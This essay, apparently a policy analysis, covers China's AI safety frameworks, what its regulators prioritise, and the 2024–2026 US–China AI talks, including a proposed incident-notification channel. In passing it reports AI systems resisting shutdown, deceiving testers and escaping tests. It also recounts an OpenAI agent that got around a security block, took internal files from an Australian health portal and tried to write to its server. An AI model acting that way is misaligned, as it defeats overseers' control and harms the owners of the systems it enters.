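Officials from the two named bodies explained the text on state television in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 Focuses On"). Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's centre asked for regular tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither dwelt on loss of control. A short television item naturally concentrates on practical matters, which are also the ones officials know how to inspect.

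The law scholar Wen Yuheng thinks the focus on agents is a structural shift in Chinese governance, because an agent's actions online now have effects in the physical world. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he also argues that protection should grow with the level of risk people find as they innovate, rather than follow a fixed balance between safety and innovation.

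The foreign ministry used the framework at once. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to American calls for slower AI development by criticising "fearmongering", Channel NewsAsia reported. The next day he cited the new framework and called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026). The two statements are compatible because China accepted the danger but rejected the idea that American companies should decide how fast everyone develops AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium draws the same distinction in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

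### What regulators do every day

The Asia Society collection contains the strongest evidence against a real change of priorities. Alvin Wang Graylin talked to people close to the regulators at the Shanghai conference in July and found that "safety" still meant security and control of information to them. The authorities concentrated on keeping AI output within state content rules and away from politically sensitive topics, and paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse.

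Chinese laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance and mostly did not prioritize loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in China. He thinks there are better prospects for cooperation against criminals and terrorists who use AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

Graylin and colleagues disagree among themselves. Triolo attended the same conference and saw a major change in thinking since 2025, with laboratories, universities and standards bodies dividing the work of evaluating advanced models. Much of the difference arises because Triolo was watching safety researchers and their institutions, while Graylin was watching regulators and companies. Triolo also concedes that Shanghai AI Lab has no evident legal power to demand access to a company's model before release.

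Graylin's conversations took place before OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became public. Since then, Wang Lihong's remarks and the third framework have made it hard to argue that the regulator gives loss of control little thought. Chen's article, however, supports Graylin, because the first concern it raises is hostile propaganda.

The binding rules of 2026 also support Graylin's view. In April, the CAC and four other agencies finished a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors and took effect in July. Regulators had thus completed binding rules on emotional dependence while the mandatory agent standard was still a draft. The main exception is the May policy on agents, though it deals with ordinary failures as much as dangerous ones.

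### Incidents or advocacy

Wang's remarks and the third framework's examples came soon after the summer's incidents and concern the same kind of failure, which suggests that the incidents prompted them. Both describe specific behaviour that testers and companies had recently reported, so the evidence for this link is stronger than the evidence linking any security essay to an official text.

Incidents explain less of the earlier developments. The May policy and Xi's speech came before the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped. The warnings about OpenClaw help to explain the policy, but they concerned leaks and hidden instructions, and the principle on loss of control dates from September 2025. No known accident explains the preface's concern with self-improvement either. Scientists had written about self-improvement for years. According to Concordia AI, a forum on frontier safety in Shanghai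 in July covered the subject, and Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou took part. American companies were also saying openly that they used AI to build newer AI.

The most plausible account combines the two. Scientists and safety organisations had helped to name loss of control, get it into the framework and attach a principle to it, so when agents began to break out of tests, regulators could fit the events into existing categories. Officials might otherwise have treated the attack on Hugging Face as one more hacking case. But loss of control would probably have remained a remote scenario in the framework if the incidents had not happened.

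The national security essays are harder to fit into this account because their more distinctive proposals, such as the register of laboratories, do not appear in Xi's, Wang's or Chen's known remarks. In 2026, national security language was most prominent when officials discussed hostile propaganda, foreign models and export controls.

Across the three frameworks, the wording on loss of control changed most. It began as speculation about future AI and became, in part, a description of existing models. OhmyNews reports that the third edition covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, and TC260's own chapter on principles calls for shared norms on catastrophic risk without naming any weapon.

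| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control | Self-improvement may exceed human control; models have resisted shutdown, deceived testers and escaped from tests; the principle now names agents |
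| CBRN misuse | AI reduces the skill a non-expert needs to make weapons | Training data and document retrieval can supply the knowledge | A call for shared norms on catastrophic risk; coverage of the catastrophic risks in the American debate, according to OhmyNews |

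## 2024 to November 2026: effects on international cooperation

The Chinese and American governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024. By November 2026 they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Between these dates, Chinese scholars began making the national security case for action on frontier risk, so their argument could have helped or hindered the talks. American chip controls and a series of alarming AI incidents also affected the talks, so the timing of each step matters.

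### How security language could matter

Foreign scientists need to know which dangerous tasks a model can perform and how the testers found out, but a security agency that takes charge of frontier risk may keep both secret. It may also stop the testers from travelling.

Anyone who makes a security argument must name a source of danger, and a rival state is the easiest to name. Chen Yixin's September 2026 article focused on hostile forces and foreign powers, and TC260's third framework lists other countries' export controls among AI's inherent risks. An official who sees foreign states as a source of danger has less reason to believe an American who reports that a model has escaped.

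Security language may also seem to confirm what foreigners already suspect. *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, published by the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, connects Beijing's broad idea of AI safety to censorship and surveillance. Readers who share this view may see a Chinese offer to cooperate on safety as an invitation to help with censorship.

But security language could also help cooperation if it persuades officials who have the authority to make commitments for their state. Scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing in March 2024, but they could not commit their governments to them.

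Security institutions also have experience of narrow agreements between enemies. The state broadcaster CCTV, in *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) ("A Turning Point for China and the US on AI?"), recalls the "red telephone", an encrypted telegram link between Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two governments signed a memorandum on it in June 1963 and opened it that August. Using it did not require either side to give up weapons or trust the other's intentions.

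### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The idea of an emergency line for AI is older than the Chinese security essays. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about one when Chinese and American leaders met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first formal talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the Americans sent a large delegation. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. CCTV later reported only that the two sides discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other subjects.

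Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, thinks that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they found the risk of losing control of AI abstract because China was focused on using AI across its economy, while American companies raced to build AGI.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He says Chinese technologists watch American AI closely, and that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had a different goal. Later statements by Chinese companies give his doubt some support. According to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief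 AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea". But these statements show what companies wanted two and a half years after Geneva, so they are weak evidence of what diplomats believed at the time.

The security essays could not have caused the problems at the Geneva talks, because the first was published seven months later. Scientists had already issued warnings, and senior Chinese scientists had agreed to the Beijing red lines only two months before the talks. Either those warnings had not reached the negotiators or the negotiators cared more about chips. An advocate could reasonably have concluded that appeals to science did not persuade diplomats, though none is known to have given this as a reason for turning to national security arguments.

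Xi and Biden made more progress in Lima that November. In the Chinese version reported by CCTV, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the Chinese wording, however, armed forces could still use AI to analyse radar data or sort warnings of an attack, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

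The Lima understanding fits the idea that security subjects suit narrow agreements. But the Chinese advocates did not contribute to it, because it came a month before the CICIR essay and nuclear weapons were a security matter long before AI became a concern.

### An interruption in 2025

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found that it "didn't seem particularly interested". The official American channel therefore lapsed in the same months that Chinese scholars were publishing their security articles, but Sullivan attributes the lapse to the new administration's preference for light regulation.

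Britain and China held a dialogue on AI in May 2025, two months after the last of the three main security articles. Chinese officials were evidently still willing to discuss AI with an American ally after the articles appeared. The dialogue is only modest evidence of continued cooperation, because governments can meet without sharing anything sensitive.

CnAISDA still had no evident staff or power to test models, so it could more easily offer foreign safety institutes contacts than test results. Its members were better placed to exchange technical work, as Shanghai AI Lab's use of British testing software suggests. Political leaders and economic officials reached the later agreements between Washington and Beijing, and published accounts mention no role for CnAISDA.

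### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived American interest in the talks. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were quietly exploring an emergency channel because the model had alarmed both. One senior official said the channel's form and level of formality were still undecided.

The timing makes Mythos a more likely cause than any Chinese essay. Both governments moved within weeks of the model's debut, whereas the essays had been out for more than a year. Security officials could also easily understand the danger from Mythos, since people in industry and government saw it as a cyberweapon that could break into banks, hospitals and government databases.

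Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

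Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to hold government talks on AI. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that they had also agreed in principle on an incident channel.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Progress was slow over the summer. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides had planned to hold at least one meeting of the dialogue before Xi's visit to Washington. A week before the visit, he said, a meeting looked entirely unlikely. He thought a lack of guardrails probably suited both leaders. Trump had accused China of encouraging American opposition to data centres, and was calling fears about AI a "hoax".

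On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. They discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026) ("China and the US Agree to Set Up an AI Dialogue"). After Xi and Trump met on 24 September, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

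The phrase "national security" therefore entered the negotiations as a test of which incidents are serious enough to report. But the phrase is standard in both countries, so an American treasury secretary could have used it without getting it from a Chinese scholar.

The agreement also did not depend on security officials. He Lifeng handles economic policy and trade talks with Washington. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. The security argument could still have reached Xi, who can commit the state on any subject. His July speech had warned of loss of control over AI, but it presented human control as a concern for everyone.

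After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV social media account, treated AI as a special case. It noted that official statements usually refer to strengthening cooperation or dialogue in a given field, whereas Xi had said that both countries should develop AI well and manage it well. The account took managing AI well to mean preventing misuse and loss of control, and wrote that the two countries had to fight side by side. This is almost the opposite of presenting the United States as the danger. However, Trump said two days after the summit that he did not want to integrate the two countries' AI programmes.

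Chen's article may have unexpectedly helped cooperation. The Los Angeles Times reported that it caught the Trump administration's attention shortly before the summit, although rogue AI was not its subject. The columnist Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen also calls for global cooperation on risks. A warning from an intelligence chief may have impressed American officials more than one from a scientist. But the governments had agreed to talk four months before Chen published the article.

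Thorbecke also gives an example of security cooperation that didn't need a summit. Calif, a small Californian company, used AI tools to find a way to take over an account on WeChat, which has more than a billion users. It told WeChat's owner, Tencent, whose engineers quickly fixed the flaw. Cooperation was easy because the danger was specific and Tencent could fix it without revealing anything valuable. There is no similarly simple fix for a laboratory that discovers its model deceiving testers.

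### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA how the channel might work. Each government would first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions, would handle the messages. In China that could mean CnAISDA or one of its members, although Triolo did not name them.

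Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to take something more serious, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

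The choice of threshold matters a great deal for loss-of-control incidents. According to CCTV, the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health data portal in June 2026 had hit a security block, found a way around it, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The damage appears to have been small, so Chan's threshold would probably exclude a similar incident in China or the United States, while Triolo's would include it. Small incidents are the best warning of larger ones, and a channel restricted to national security emergencies would miss many of them.

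The same case shows why domestic reporting has to come first, since a government cannot pass on news that its own companies have not discovered or reported. OpenAI noticed the breach only during a review in August and told Australia on 10 September.

Neither country had a complete reporting system when the leaders agreed on the channel. On 4 October 2026 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to assess AI's risks. VOA expected the task force to review incident-reporting systems, but its assessment was not due until early February 2027. China's written policy was further along. TC260 had asked companies in its September 2025 guidelines to report significant incidents, though the guidelines did not specifically mention loss of control. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for monitoring, risk-warning and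 emergency-response systems for AI, and left ministries to define companies' duties.

### Proposals from security scholars

Shortly after the Washington summit, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed that the two countries develop a common language for AI risk. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency that relayed the South China Morning Post's report, he argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a firm line between safe and dangerous, so governments should adjust their response as the risk changes. He said they should build a shared understanding first and leave comprehensive rules until later.

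Liu wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on answers to practical questions:

- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- At what point should a developer slow or stop training?

A common vocabulary would make an incident channel more useful. If an American laboratory reported that a model had "escaped", Chinese officials would need to know whether it had opened a forbidden website or copied itself onto outside computers, because the second case might require them to search their own networks. Definitions agreed in advance would let a short message convey this, so officials would not have to negotiate its meaning during the emergency.

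Liu also says neither country needs to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. He wants a minimum of joint risk management that can continue even if competition worsens. Limited disclosure suits officials who worry about secrets, which is probably one reason a scholar at an MSS-affiliated institute could make the proposal.

Some of his other requests favour China. He wants stricter oversight of the leading AI companies and thinks American ones should be the first to disclose information about risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed. He also proposes turning mature safety techniques into public goods. American officials trying to protect a technological lead may see these requests as demands for access.

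Liu prefers flexible responses over abstract red lines, whereas the scientists in Beijing had named five such lines and Shanghai AI Lab had published its own. But an answer to his third question, about when to stop training, would be much like a red line. Perhaps he objects mainly to setting limits before the two countries agree on what they are measuring.

Li Yan, CICIR's specialist on technology and cybersecurity, presents similar ideas in *從斷鏈走向智能向善* ("From Broken Supply Chains to AI for Good"), an article for the Hong Kong site HK01. She suggests that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme-risk scenarios together. A joint exercise would go further than Liu's vocabulary, since officials would have to show one another how they make decisions in a crisis.

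Li also proposes that the two countries share experience, with China explaining its rules on algorithms, deepfakes and agents, and the United States explaining how it deploys frontier models safely and how companies share information with government. She criticises supply-chain cut-offs and "over-securitisation" (*fan anquanhua*), by which she means American policy. In 2024 she had used "securitisation" approvingly to describe protecting national security. Her position is consistent if security measures are legitimate when they address a real danger and excessive when they serve competition, but each government will judge its own measures legitimate.

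Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying heads, also distinguished competition from shared danger. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao, who counted AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared risks. He wanted each side to name the departments responsible and specify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo asked for clear conditions for making contact in a crisis.

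These proposals are the best evidence that security scholars can support cooperation. CICIR's December 2024 essay said little about loss of control, but by 2026 dangerous autonomy was central to Liu's proposal. It is much harder to show that the scholars influenced the agreement. Officials had discussed an emergency channel by May, and Liu's article appeared after the summit had approved one.

### American doubts

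Remler raised a second doubt before the September summit. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Communist Party would certainly dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from this that Beijing sees an international problem that requires negotiation, particularly while it believes it is at a disadvantage.

His objection challenges the core of the security argument. A government that fears for its own rule can respond by tightening control at home, and China's doctrine makes political security the fundamental task. To justify cooperation, an advocate must also argue that no country can contain the danger alone. Lu Chuanying had made part of that case at Alibaba in April 2025 by pointing to the two countries' shared concerns. Li adds that a serious accident would harm all of humanity, whichever country caused it.

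Chan thinks that falling behind has made China more willing to discuss an agreement, and he notes that officials mention loss of control in speeches more and more often. The September summit partly supports him, because Beijing accepted a dialogue and a channel while it was behind. But China did not promise any limits, so the agreement does not resolve Remler's doubt about whether China wants a negotiated solution to loss of control.

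Other Americans suspect that Chinese talk of shared danger is a bargaining tactic to slow American laboratories down. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which Washington came to see as bad for American companies. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said "You cannot do safety from second place" in arguing that the United States must stay ahead.

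Top American officials also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. This is a serious problem for a limit on training, because a government could build a forbidden model in secret. It matters less for a notification channel, which doesn't require either side to stop doing anything, although neither could be sure that the other was reporting every incident.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, wants the United States and China to monitor each other so that neither builds self-improving AI. He also wants the US government to treat superintelligence as a core national security threat. Anyone pursuing both goals would have to use security language to persuade intelligence services to let a rival's inspectors into their country's most valuable laboratories, even though those services' job is to prevent such access.

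Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He said the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still considered dialogue useful for understanding risks and building confidence, VOA reported.

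### Shenzhen, November 2026

Experts expected little from the next meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Bessent was more ambitious. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would bring the countries closer to the compatible standards Lu hoped for, and would reveal less than giving each other access to the models.

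On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may express only the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slower development. It went well beyond anything in the paragraph on technology in Chen's national security essay, which *Qiushi* published in April 2025.

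Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article covers this in one sentence, between its coverage of drugs and fraud and its coverage of Taiwan. It does not report whether the AI dialogue held a session.

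The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA says no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The American and Chinese accounts of the two autumn summits differ in other ways too.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
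|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | China–US AI dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| "Super intelligence" as a term, September | China respects the American usage | Both leaders agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" |
| Control of AI, November | AI should always remain under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails" |
| Military AI, November | Not in Xinhua's report | Humans must always be involved in military decisions |

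Bessent described the military understanding in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone that selects a single target, but the second might not. The understanding is wider than the one in Lima, which concerned nuclear weapons, but much less firm. China has published no matching statement that other governments could hold it to.

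Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the principle and thinks clear limits are necessary. He told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than an enemy.

In a case that CNN reported and CCTV retold in October, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military prepared to board the ship in the belief that it carried nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time and found that AI had helped to write it. People were involved throughout, but the error almost led to a boarding because they trusted the report.

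It was also unclear whether the incident channel was working. Rudd said in early October that he understood it had begun to operate, but five weeks later Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it. Trump's position was unclear too. He spoke of joint guardrails with Xi, but in the same week told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### Secrecy and travel

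The clearest restriction on Chinese AI researchers is the reported surrender of passports at DeepSeek in early 2025. Such restrictions can damage safety cooperation by preventing engineers from travelling to explain their tests to colleagues abroad. But the reported reason was to protect state secrets. A government that wanted only to protect its technological lead would do the same, and the known arguments of the CICIR essay, Lu and the CASTED researchers do not include a call for travel limits.

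Secrecy is also a problem for the incident channel. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that whether it survives would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An honest report of a cyber incident might reveal a weakness that the other country's hackers could use. American companies and agencies would have to weigh this risk too, so the difficulty does not come from Chinese doctrine alone.

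### Chips and rivalry

Competition over technology explains most of the difficulties in these talks better than the security argument does. In Geneva, Chinese officials turned the discussion to export controls before any of the essays were written. In 2025 the American side lost interest. In 2026 both governments returned to the subject after American AI systems frightened them, but they made only small commitments because each wanted to win the competition.

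On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely, including chips in data centres outside China. Mint reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rules. The Treasury, which was responsible for the AI dialogue, was therefore also tightening the controls that had derailed the first talks.

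American officials, too, describe the other country as part of the danger. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told the newspaper that both sides had to manage the dispute to keep relations from deteriorating. Xi and Trump still met, and Xi asked for closer coordination on AI. In Geneva, the Chinese side had spent its time complaining about chips and had dismissed loss of control as theory. Chinese priorities had since shifted, although the chip dispute had not eased.

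Security language caused some of the damage to cooperation, since Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds and Beijing responds with warnings about foreign models and supply chains. Both governments were talking about technology they wanted to protect or deny each other. By contrast, the Chinese scholars who applied security language to AI catastrophe were, by 2026, mostly asking for hotlines, shared definitions and joint exercises.
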